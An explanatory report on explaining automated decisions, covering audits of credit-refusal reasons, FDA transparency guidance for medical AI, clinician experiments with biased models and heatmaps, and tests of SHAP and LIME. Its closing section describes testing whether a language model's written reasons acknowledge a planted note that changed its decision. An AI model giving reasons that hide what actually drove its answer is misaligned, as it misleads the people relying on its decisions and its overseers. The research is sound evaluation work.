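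Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the parameters, having them work in secure rooms at the company, or requiring them to keep information confidential, as financial auditors must. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person.

Outsiders who have only decision letters are in a much weaker position. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor or consumer group that collects people's data, decisions and explanations and checks whether they are consistent. To check a local explanation, such as one from LIME, the auditor must find several applicants similar to the person who received it and check how often the explanation correctly predicts the model's decisions about them.

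Those applicants may not exist. Suppose each explanation covers a tenth of the range of every input, and applicants are spread evenly. With three inputs, one applicant in 1,000 falls inside the area an explanation covers, so a group that collects 10,000 letters would find about ten to compare. With ten inputs, the share is one in ten billion, and the group would almost certainly find nobody. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows as these areas shrink, and conclude that for complex models only an auditor with more access can check the explanations. Their proof does not cover SHAP, which doesn't define such an area. The list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert proposed in CK's case would therefore be most useful for a simple scorecard.

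### Is a company's own explanation good evidence?

The part-time gap could lead to a fine or a lawsuit, so the lender has little reason to draw attention to it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this an adversarial context, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. Developers who debug their own model are in a cooperative context, where everyone wants the most informative explanation.

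Bordt and colleagues argue that there is generally no single true reason for a complex model's decision, so a company can choose among many defensible explanations without lying. On a standard set of German credit data with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. They also trained two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, and found that the same explanation method could give different explanations for a prediction both models made. A company can therefore choose explanations that are hard to contest, and an outsider has no correct explanation to compare them with.

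Bordt and colleagues argue that letting a regulator check a company's explanations does not make them useful. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, the regulator must be able to submit cases to the model. But a regulator who can do that can test directly for discrimination and ignore the explanations. They also warn that documentation may give an appearance of objectivity, because checking a large team's work takes a great deal of staff and money even when all the code and data are open.

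*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a bank's customers could check an explanation without learning the parameters of the bank's model. The bank first makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which keeps the model secret and prevents the bank from swapping it for another. Each customer then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that the bank computed the explanation correctly, with the stated method and the committed model. In tests on neural networks with standard LIME, generating a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took about a tenth of a second.

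The proof would stop a bank from explaining one model while using another. If the bank had fixed the settings in advance, the proof would also stop it from adjusting the method for each customer. But the bank still chooses the model, the method and the settings at the start, and the proof does not show that these choices were good or that the model is lawful.

*XAudit* (2022) challenges the claim that explanations are redundant once an auditor can test the model. In its experiments, auditors who received explanations along with the outputs needed significantly fewer queries on average, which could matter to an authority with a small budget. However, Bordt and colleagues worry about incorrect explanations, which the study leaves to future research.

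Full access to the explanation procedure does not remove the doubt either. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that an auditor can check whether explanations follow the rule a company says it used to select them. But two rules can give the same explanations in every case the auditor examines, so the auditor cannot be sure which one the company used.

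The argument is a good warning to regulators not to treat a company's explanations as proof that its system is fair. It is a weaker reason to stop collecting them, because a letter explaining a decision also commits the lender to a claim that a supervisor can test. If the bank tells 200 people that they would have been approved with debts of €10,000, a supervisor can rerun their applications with that figure. If the model still rejects any of them, that is evidence that the bank misinformed those customers. A ranking of reasons is harder to check this way unless the bank also discloses its method and comparison group.

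## What do doctors, patients and device reviewers need from medical AI?

In a hypothetical case, an 84-year-old man arrives at a hospital struggling to breathe, and a program that analyses chest X-rays flags pneumonia. The program gives more false alarms for people over 80, but his doctor doesn't know that. She has to decide whether to give him antibiotics or treat him for heart failure. An explanation of this one output might help her notice a mistake, but only tests on many patients can reveal the higher rate of false alarms in older people.

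The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, relies heavily on such tests when it reviews a device before sale. It also advises manufacturers on what to tell doctors and patients. Some software is exempt from device regulation if doctors can check the basis of its advice for themselves.

### The 2024 transparency principles

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. One aim was to bring countries' expectations closer together, according to *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Tazbaz, 2024).

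The FDA and its partners define transparency as how clearly appropriate information about a device is communicated to the people who need it. They include doctors, patients and caregivers who use the device, patients treated with it, and administrators and insurers who make decisions about it. These people may need to know the device's medical purpose, how it fits into their work, how well it performs, and where it is likely to fail. For example, a manufacturer might warn that its training data included few people over 80.

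Two of the definitions concern explanation directly. A device's "logic" is information about how it reached an output, or the basis for a decision or action. "Explainability" is the degree to which that logic can be explained so that a person understands it. The regulators say that providing the logic is valuable "when this information is available and easily understood", because it helps people assess an output critically when making decisions about care.

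A manufacturer whose neural network has no easily understood logic can therefore omit a description of that logic and still follow the principles. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse for failing to explain an automated decision. The regulators' condition has some merit because it doesn't push manufacturers to give a simple but inaccurate explanation of a complicated model. But the doctor may then get no reason for the output.

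The principles also cover timing and presentation. A hospital needs detailed information before it buys a device, and its staff need to hear about later updates. A warning may work best if it appears on the screen when it is relevant, for instance when an image differs from those the manufacturer used in testing. The regulators recommend tailoring this information to its users, with plain language for some and technical language for specialists. They hope that transparency will build trust, but this will only help patients if doctors also learn when they shouldn't rely on a result.

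### What the FDA asks manufacturers for

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025, covers what manufacturers should submit for review and what they should put in the labelling. Labelling includes the instructions and other written material that come with a device.

The reviewers want a model description detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. They also want to know who will use the device, how much of the work it automates compared with current practice, and what its screens look like. Even a complete description of the X-ray program would not show whether it works on patients whose data were not used to train it, so much of the draft concerns testing.

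The manufacturer should keep its test data away from the developers and generally collect it at different sites from the training data. Suppose the program learned at one hospital that images from a portable scanner usually show pneumonia, because staff there use that scanner for the sickest patients. This shortcut would raise the program's score in a test at the same hospital, but a test elsewhere might expose it. The FDA suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The experts who label the images should work without seeing each other's answers. The manufacturer should also account for any difference between the version it tested and the version it sells.

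The FDA also asks for results in subgroups, such as patients of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and for different sites and equipment. In an invented test of the X-ray program on 2,000 patients, half of whom have pneumonia, the results might be:

| | Under 80 | 80 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 720 | 180 | 900 |
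| Patients without pneumonia | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are correct | **90%** | **60%** | **82%** |

The program finds 90% of pneumonia cases in both age groups, but it wrongly flags 60% of the older patients who don't have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the younger ones. If the label gives only the overall result, the doctor will think that a flag is right 82% of the time, when for her 84-year-old patient the figure is 60%. That figure would be lower at a hospital where pneumonia is less common, falling to 27% if only a fifth of the older patients there had it.

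The draft therefore recommends that labelling include performance in important subgroups, with confidence intervals to show how uncertain each estimate is. If the 60% came from only 30 flagged patients, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 42% and 75%. The label should also give the sources of the training and test data, the meaning of the output, and the device's known limitations. It should explain any visualisations the device displays to put its output in context.

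The labelling list doesn't include a reason for each output, but the FDA wants evidence that people can use the information they get. It treats misunderstood or missing information as a safety risk. Depending on the device, the manufacturer may need to test whether users interpret the output correctly and apply it safely. A heatmap that doctors routinely misread could count against a device even if it accurately showed what the model had used.

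As of December 2026, the draft is still not final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish if resources permitted. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the FDA had moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027. Even a final version would not be binding, although the safety and labelling laws behind it are.

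The FDA is still deciding how to regulate devices that use generative AI. On 18 August, it asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). It plans to draft guidance during fiscal 2027.

### When a doctor's own review can replace the regulator's

The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in December 2016, excludes some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

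1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

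The X-ray program analyses an image, so it fails the first criterion and would remain a device however good its explanations were. The fourth criterion matters for software that works from medical records and published research.

The latest interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January with a minor correction to the 6 January version, which had replaced the 2022 guidance. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed unnecessary conditions. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that recommends a single option if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

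Two of the FDA's example programs differ almost only in what the doctor can check. Both rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for results relevant to the patient's diagnosis and demographics. Neither is for urgent decisions, and both show the doctor which patient information they use.

| | Chemotherapy program | Depression program |
|---|---|---|
| Studies behind the ranking | The doctor gets the full reports and a summary of each study's strength | The doctor doesn't get the full reports |
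| Connection to this patient | The program identifies the studies that match the patient most closely | The program does not identify them |
| Other considerations | The program shows the warnings on the drug's label | The program does not show them |
| Legal status | Not a device | Device |

Suppose the chemotherapy program ranks a drug first because of a trial in people aged 50 to 70. An oncologist with an 82-year-old patient can open the report, see the age range and decide that the trial has little relevance to her patient. The depression program's top-ranked drug might also be there because of evidence from patients unlike the psychiatrist's, but the psychiatrist couldn't tell from the information provided.

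The depression program is still allowed, but it remains a device, and the FDA focuses its oversight on software like it. Software that gives doctors enough to review can avoid FDA oversight, so manufacturers have a reason to be open about how their software works. American credit law has no comparable bargain, because a lender must give applicants reasons however closely a supervisor examines its model.

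The FDA describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Despite the large training set, the program fails the fourth criterion and counts as a device because the manufacturer hasn't adequately disclosed which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

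The FDA allows AI or statistical methods to produce the recommendations and does not require an interpretable model. But the doctor should get a plain-language account of how the manufacturer developed and tested the software, along with relevant details about the patient, including any missing data. It also helps if she can see how the software applied its logic to this patient. A list of influential variables from a post-hoc method would help with this only if it accurately reflected how the model reached its recommendation. Otherwise, the doctor would start her review from false information.

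Doctors also need time to review the software's advice. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because users are unlikely to have time to check the basis of its advice. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. In urgent situations, doctors are more likely to follow bad advice or fail to act because no alarm sounded.

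The criterion's main weakness is that it concerns what the software is intended to make possible. An oncologist with 40 patients to see may have access to every trial report and read none of them. The FDA says developers may need to run usability tests in some cases, but its guidance doesn't generally require them.

### The patient's position

Software that gives recommendations directly to patients or caregivers counts as a device, however well it explains its recommendations, because the exclusion covers only software for health professionals. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products. In its 2025 draft, the FDA asks for material at an appropriate reading level about the purpose, risks and limitations of AI-enabled devices that patients operate or use to make decisions.

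The 84-year-old doesn't operate the X-ray program, so he may never see any of this. The transparency principles list patients as a relevant audience but don't entitle him to an explanation. FDA guidance carries a standard notice that it "does not establish any rights for any person".

In the European Union, he probably wouldn't have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act either, because most medical devices are not Annex III systems. But Annex III does list emergency triage systems, so if one ranked him as non-urgent and he waited six hours, he could ask for an explanation once the high-risk rules apply.

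The patient can use the GDPR to request his personal data, which should include the program's result if the hospital stored it. The GDPR's right to an explanation helps him less, because his doctor, rather than the program, chose the treatment.

| | Device reviewer | Doctor | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the device safe and effective for the people it is meant for? | Should I rely on this output for this patient? | How did the device affect my care, and what are the risks? |
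| Most useful evidence | Tests at independent sites, subgroup results, studies of how people use the device | Performance in similar patients, limitations, the basis of the output | A plain account of the device's role, its reliability for people like them, and the alternatives |
| When they need it | Before sale and after significant changes | Before deciding on treatment | Before agreeing to treatment, and afterwards if something goes wrong |

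These needs overlap. The 60% figure for older patients would help the reviewer decide whether the device needs a warning, prompt the doctor to order another test, and give the patient a reason to ask for one. A heatmap of the patient's X-ray would mainly be for the doctor and would offer the reviewer and the patient very little. Researchers have directly tested whether such heatmaps help doctors.

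### Do explanations protect doctors from a faulty model?

In a randomised experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition.

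The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI and then six with its predictions. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for instance to give a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. When the model was biased, the heatmaps could highlight areas unrelated to the disease, which gave attentive clinicians a chance to catch the error.

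| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard one, and the heatmaps prevented little of that harm. Results for the biased model with and without heatmaps differed by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment could not rule out either a moderate benefit or a slight harm from the heatmaps. The experiment was an online survey, so participants could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. About two-thirds of them had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might make the heatmaps more useful.

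Some heatmaps also highlight the wrong place when the model is working normally. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods of producing heatmaps for ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. They measured how far the highlighted areas overlapped with radiologists' outlines of each abnormality, and whether the most strongly highlighted point fell inside those outlines. A separate group of radiologists provided a human benchmark.

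All seven methods were significantly worse than the radiologists at locating the abnormalities. Grad-CAM, the best overall, trailed the radiologists most on small abnormalities and those with complex shapes, where a doctor might most want help. It located abnormalities better when the model was more confident.

A heatmap can accurately show what the model relied on and still match a radiologist's outline poorly. If the model detected pneumonia from a marker that a technician had placed beside the patient's shoulder, a faithful heatmap would highlight the marker and score badly. Comparing heatmaps with outlines shows that doctors cannot count on heatmaps to find the disease, but separating the model's errors from the explanation method's requires other tests.

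The type of explanation may affect how well physicians use AI advice. In a 2024 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Drew Prinster and colleagues showed 220 physicians AI advice about chest X-rays. Some saw a local explanation, which highlighted part of the image, and others saw a global one, which compared the image with examples from the system's training. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, neither kind of explanation did much to help physicians resist it, and they were right only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

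Explanations designed around doctors' own reasoning have given somewhat better results. In a 2025 study by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. One AI system gave only its diagnosis, while another also explained it using features that dermatologists look for. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two diagnoses, was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations than with the diagnosis alone. The improvement was small, and it came from a tailored system rather than a general-purpose heatmap.

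A more persuasive explanation can also change what doctors do without making them more accurate. In another 2025 study, Sujeong Hur and colleagues asked 63 physicians how much blood to order before an operation, showed them a system's advice, and let them revise their answers. The researchers scored how far each physician moved towards the advice, from 0 for no change to 1 for complete agreement. The average was 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart added, and 0.73 with both the chart and a written clinical explanation.

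A physician who had planned to order two units and was advised to order six would thus order four on average with the advice alone, and almost five with both explanations. This is good for patients if six is right, but if six is wrong, the written explanation has moved the physician closer to the mistake. Higher acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is useful, and a manufacturer that wants to show a benefit should test its explanations with both right and wrong advice.

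### Should doctors rely on validation instead?

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer "false hope" to doctors and patients who want reassurance about individual decisions. A heatmap might highlight the lower part of a lung without showing what the model responded to there, which could be fluid, the edge of the heart or some texture that means nothing to a radiologist. The doctor has to guess, and she will tend to assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself.

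Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, including tests on data from other hospitals. Medicine already works partly this way. Doctors rely on clinical trials to learn whether drugs are safe and effective, and they prescribed paracetamol for decades while its mechanism was only partly understood. Ghassemi and colleagues still thought developers and auditors could use explanation methods to look for faults across a whole system.

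Jabbour's later experiment supports much of this. The heatmaps gave clinicians little measurable protection from a model that was biased by age. But a simple comparison of the model's results for patients above and below 80 could have exposed the bias before anyone used the model.

But validation only covers the groups and conditions that somebody tested. If the X-ray program's manufacturer had included only six people over 80, the results would have been too uncertain to reveal the problem. A device can also become less accurate after approval, when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts seeing different patients. And a doctor who knows that 60% of flags are correct in older patients still has to decide whether this man's flag is correct. A faithful explanation could help her if it showed that the program had responded to a scar from an old operation.

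Explanations can also reveal why a model passed its tests. In another 2021 study, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined models that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays but performed much worse on images from other hospitals. Using explanation methods, the researchers found that the models had relied partly on text markers and on how patients were positioned. Developers need to know such causes to fix the failure. This use of explanations is compatible with what Ghassemi and colleagues recommended, because the researchers were investigating models rather than treating patients.

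Cynthia Rudin argues that the weakness of post-hoc explanations is a reason to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions wherever possible. This is easiest for a risk score based on a few items in a patient's record, such as age, blood pressure and kidney function. It is harder for X-rays, where the inputs are millions of pixels, though researchers have built models that compare parts of an image with known examples. Doctors would still need evidence that an interpretable model works, because a rule that anyone can read may be wrong for some patients, such as those over 80.

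## Do explanation methods report what the model did?

A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it describes. Tests on credit data suggest that the better methods usually identify inputs that mattered to a refusal. These methods are much less reliable at showing what would have happened if one of those inputs had been different, which is often what the applicant wants to know.

### How SHAP divides up a decision

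SHAP starts from a comparison applicant and switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the standard formula for the contribution of an input j:

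φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that doesn't include j. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are fixed at the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j, and the second is the change in the average output when j is also fixed.

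The contributions always add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the average output, and an input that never affects the output gets zero. The number of sets of inputs to consider grows from eight with three inputs to more than a million with 20, so software usually estimates the contributions.

### Two lenders, the same reasons, opposite advice

Suppose lender A refuses people only if they have both a low income and high debt, while lender B refuses anyone who has either problem.

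| Applicant | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | Approves | Approves |
| Low income only | Approves | Refuses |
| High debt only | Approves | Refuses |
| Both problems | Refuses | Refuses |

Both lenders refuse an applicant who has both problems. To explain the refusals, we count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and compare her with someone who has neither problem.

At lender A, switching to her low income first changes nothing, and then switching to her high debt causes the refusal. Debt gets 1 and income gets 0. In the other order, income gets 1 and debt gets 0, so each averages one half. At lender B, whichever switch comes first causes the refusal and the second adds nothing, so each again averages one half.

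Both lenders could therefore send her the same letter, giving income and debt equal weight. But if she pays off her debts, lender A will approve her and lender B will refuse her again. The SHAP calculation is correct, but its averaging removed the information she needed. Shanklin and colleagues use the same two kinds of rule in their analysis of the Wells Fargo method.

The numbers also depend on how a lender groups its inputs. A lender might refuse only people who have a low income, high card debt and a high student loan. If SHAP compares a refused applicant with someone who has none of these, it attributes one third of the refusal to each input, so the two debts together account for two thirds. If the lender merges the debts into one input before running SHAP, debt and income each account for half, and debt is no longer the main reason.

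### How LIME and counterfactual search treat the same refusals

For the two lenders, LIME's altered copies of the application could be the four profiles in the table. If they all count equally, the best-fitting formulas are:

Lender A: refusal = −¼ + ½ × low income + ½ × high debt

Lender B: refusal = ¼ + ½ × low income + ½ × high debt

The weights are the same as SHAP's and the same for both lenders, but the constants differ. With one problem fixed, lender A's formula gives ¼, which is closer to approval, and lender B's gives ¾. Someone with the full formulas could use the constants to tell the lenders apart, but a list of reasons leaves them out.

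In practice, LIME gives closer copies more weight. If each change to her profile halves a copy's weight, income and debt get two thirds each at lender A and one third each at lender B. The numbers now differ between the lenders only because somebody chose that setting, and the letter would still show income and debt tied. For a real model, the developer must also choose how widely to spread the copies. Few copies will get a different decision if they are all too close to the applicant, but LIME's straight-line formula may fit the model badly if they are too far away. LIME reports how well the formula fits, which gives some warning of a bad fit.

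In counterfactual search, the software instead repeatedly changes some inputs and reruns the model until the decision changes, trying to keep the changes few and small. At lender A, it would find that either a higher income or a lower debt is enough, and at lender B that she needs both.

With hundreds of inputs, however, there are too many combinations to try, and many changes that would alter the model's decision are impossible in real life. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) describes how software companies dealt with these problems. One company took the four changeable inputs with the largest SHAP values and moved them all in equal steps until the model approved the applicant. Another looked for a group of approved applicants whose profile the refused person could realistically reach. Others used automated search with rules that blocked impossible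 changes.

### What counts as a faithful explanation in a test?

Researchers often test an explanation by removing the inputs it names. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when those inputs are removed. A large fall suggests that the decision depended on them. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only those inputs are kept. A small fall suggests that they were enough to produce the decision.

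Suppose each lender's letter gives low income as its only reason. "Removing" an input here means replacing it with the value of someone who doesn't have the problem.

| Test of the reason "low income" | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score without it (higher is better) | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in score with nothing else (lower is better) | 1 | 0 |

At lender A, low income gets the best possible result on the first test and the worst on the second, because it was necessary for the refusal but not enough to cause it. At lender B, the results are reversed, because low income was enough to cause the refusal but not necessary for it.

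A third measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the changes an explanation predicts and the changes that occur, so lower is better. Read as a prediction, the SHAP value of ½ means that fixing the applicant's income should lower the refusal score by ½. The score falls by 1 at lender A and doesn't fall at all at lender B. The squared error is ¼ in both cases, although the prediction was too low for lender A and too high for lender B.

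In a November 2026 paper, Shanklin and colleagues compare eight measures of faithfulness and prove that each can rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from the others. They conclude that the general demand for explanations to be faithful is incomplete. Before testing an explanation, someone has to decide which claim about the model to test. For example, "low income was a reason" might mean that the refusal depended on low income, that low income was enough for a refusal, or that it accounted for the largest share of the score.

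This is probably the most useful recent advance for regulators. Earlier researchers had shown that the measures conflict, and some had concluded that the measures were too unreliable to use. A regulator can now ask a software vendor which claim it tested, and whether a borrower will understand the letter to be making that same claim. A vendor that reports only a high "faithfulness score" has answered neither question.

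Removing inputs can also create unrealistic cases. If a tester sets an applicant's income to zero but leaves a large mortgage in place, the model may behave strangely because its training data included no one like that. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model without the named inputs and measuring how much accuracy it loses. But this tests a new model, and an outside auditor usually cannot retrain the old one.

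A cleaner test uses a model whose workings are already known, such as the three-input formula for the €10,000 loan. The researcher runs the explanation method as if the formula were secret and checks whether the method recovers the right weights. A large neural network has no known correct explanation to compare against, and a method that passes on a simple model may still fail on a complex one.

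### Tests of refusal reasons on American credit data

FinRegLab, an American research organisation, ran the largest public test of software that gives reasons for credit refusals, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. They trained several models on credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and selected 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10% to treat as refusals. They then used each of five companies' tools and four open-source versions to identify the four inputs that drove each refusal.

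Blattner and Spiess checked the results in two ways. First, they looked for other applicants who closely resembled the refused applicant on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse most of these applicants too. Second, they changed the four inputs and recalculated the refused applicant's risk. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four random inputs.

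The table gives averages for a simple statistical model and for two complex ones, a neural network and a model built from many decision trees, both with hundreds of inputs.

| How the tool chose four inputs | Similar applicants approved, simple model | Similar applicants approved, complex models | Refusals overturned by changing the inputs, simple model | Refusals overturned by changing the inputs, complex models |
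|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 9% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| At random | 27% | 33% | 2% | 2% |

For the complex models, the SHAP tools in the table clearly found inputs that mattered, while LIME did little better than chance. LIME was much more competitive on the simple model, and changing the inputs it named overturned more refusals. A lender that tested its software only on a simple model could easily choose the wrong tool for a complex one.

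A small decision about how to use SHAP also made a large difference. Two tools ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. A large negative value means the input helped the applicant, so these tools could list a strength as a reason for refusal. With one of these tools, the complex models approved 24% of the similar applicants.

The tools often disagreed about individual people. For the complex models, two SHAP tools of the better kind agreed on an average of 1.8 reasons out of four, while two LIME tools agreed on 0.3. Much of the disagreement between the SHAP tools was over closely related inputs, such as payments 30 days late and payments 60 days late. A letter that lists only "late payments" would hide that difference.

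The companies also had the much harder task of finding changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. On average, their suggestions led to approval for 80% of applicants under the simple model, but only 36% under the tree model and 27% under the neural network. The most successful tool for the tree model got 98% of applicants approved, but it required an average of 235 changes per person, too many to list in a letter.

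These results are three years old, and the companies may have improved their software since. The models were also simpler and less polished than those in commercial use. Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the tests can show which tools did better than others or better than chance, but not that any list of four reasons was correct. The tests also did not cover the step where a lender turns technical inputs into the phrases a customer reads, so they would miss errors introduced there.

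### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools, and 21 said they often got conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Disagreement tended to be worse for data with more inputs and for more complex models. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, but two methods that work pixel by pixel produced almost unrelated rankings.

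Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. LIME and SHAP calculate different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't prove that either has failed. But it means that a lender's choice of software can determine which reasons a customer gets.

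*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept roughly the same rank from model to model, but the ranks of those in the middle varied a lot. If this holds for other lenders, the first reason a lender gives an applicant may be fairly stable, but the third or fourth could change when the lender retrains its model, even if nothing about the applicant has changed.

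### What an attribution cannot tell the applicant

There is also a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from SHAP values alone. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees an input's attribution and wants to know how the model would respond if that input changed, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the risk score. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

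- The method is complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the average output.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the inputs don't interact, each one gets the contribution it would have by itself.
- The input can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and some of the comparison data lies outside the range being asked about.
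- The model could be any of a rich set, which includes models that behave in the way being tested near the applicant and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere.

SHAP meets the first two conditions, and ordinary neural networks generally meet the last. Under these conditions, no way of reading the attribution alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Suppose a rule for reading SHAP values is right at least 80% of the time for every model in which more income raises the score. Then for some models in which more income lowers the score, the rule is right no more than about 20% of the time. Someone could do equally well by ignoring the SHAP values and answering "raises" at random 80% of the time.

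A SHAP value does not show whether earning more would raise or lower an applicant's predicted risk, even when income is the model's only input. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the applicant and its average prediction, a property called completeness. If her predicted risk is 33% and the average is 20%, the SHAP value for income must be 13 percentage points. Two models could both produce these figures, and therefore the same SHAP value, even if earning €1,000 more would lower her predicted risk in one and raise it in the other.

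Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of them. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images.

This result is compatible with FinRegLab's finding that SHAP beat LIME on complex models, because the two studies measured different things. In the FinRegLab study, Blattner and Spiess tested whether four inputs together helped to separate refused applicants from approved ones, and they already knew which direction was favourable. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether an attribution reveals the direction for a single input.

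Lenders can also avoid part of the problem when they build the model. If they constrain it so that a higher income never increases the predicted risk, the last assumption no longer holds for questions about the direction of income's effect. The applicant then knows without any attribution that a higher income won't raise her predicted risk, but she still doesn't know how much more income she would need to be approved.

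The alternative is to test the model directly by changing its inputs and measuring how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model with ten inputs and an output that can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This is practical for a bank testing its own model, but impossible for a customer who has only a letter and can't run the model.

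Popoola and Sheppard extend the warning to discrimination. A model might approve a man and a woman who are otherwise identical, but count debt more heavily against the woman. They argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model treats groups the same way, because this is a causal question that observed data can't settle without further assumptions.

### Reasons written by language models

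A language model can write reasons for a decision in prose, which is usually easier to read than a chart of SHAP values. If a bank uses a language model only to turn another model's SHAP values into a letter, the bank can check the letter against those values. But if the language model itself recommends the refusal, the bank has no separate calculation to check the stated reasons against. Those reasons are also generated text, and they may leave out whatever changed the model's answer.

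Researchers can test this by adding information that might sway the model. Suppose a bank has a language model decide 1,000 applications and explain each decision, then runs them again with a note saying that a colleague has already refused the applicant. If 200 decisions change from approval to refusal, the note probably caused most of those changes. If 140 of the explanations for those 200 refusals mention the note, the acknowledgement rate is 70%. Researchers can't use the other 800 cases to measure faithfulness, because the note didn't change the result.

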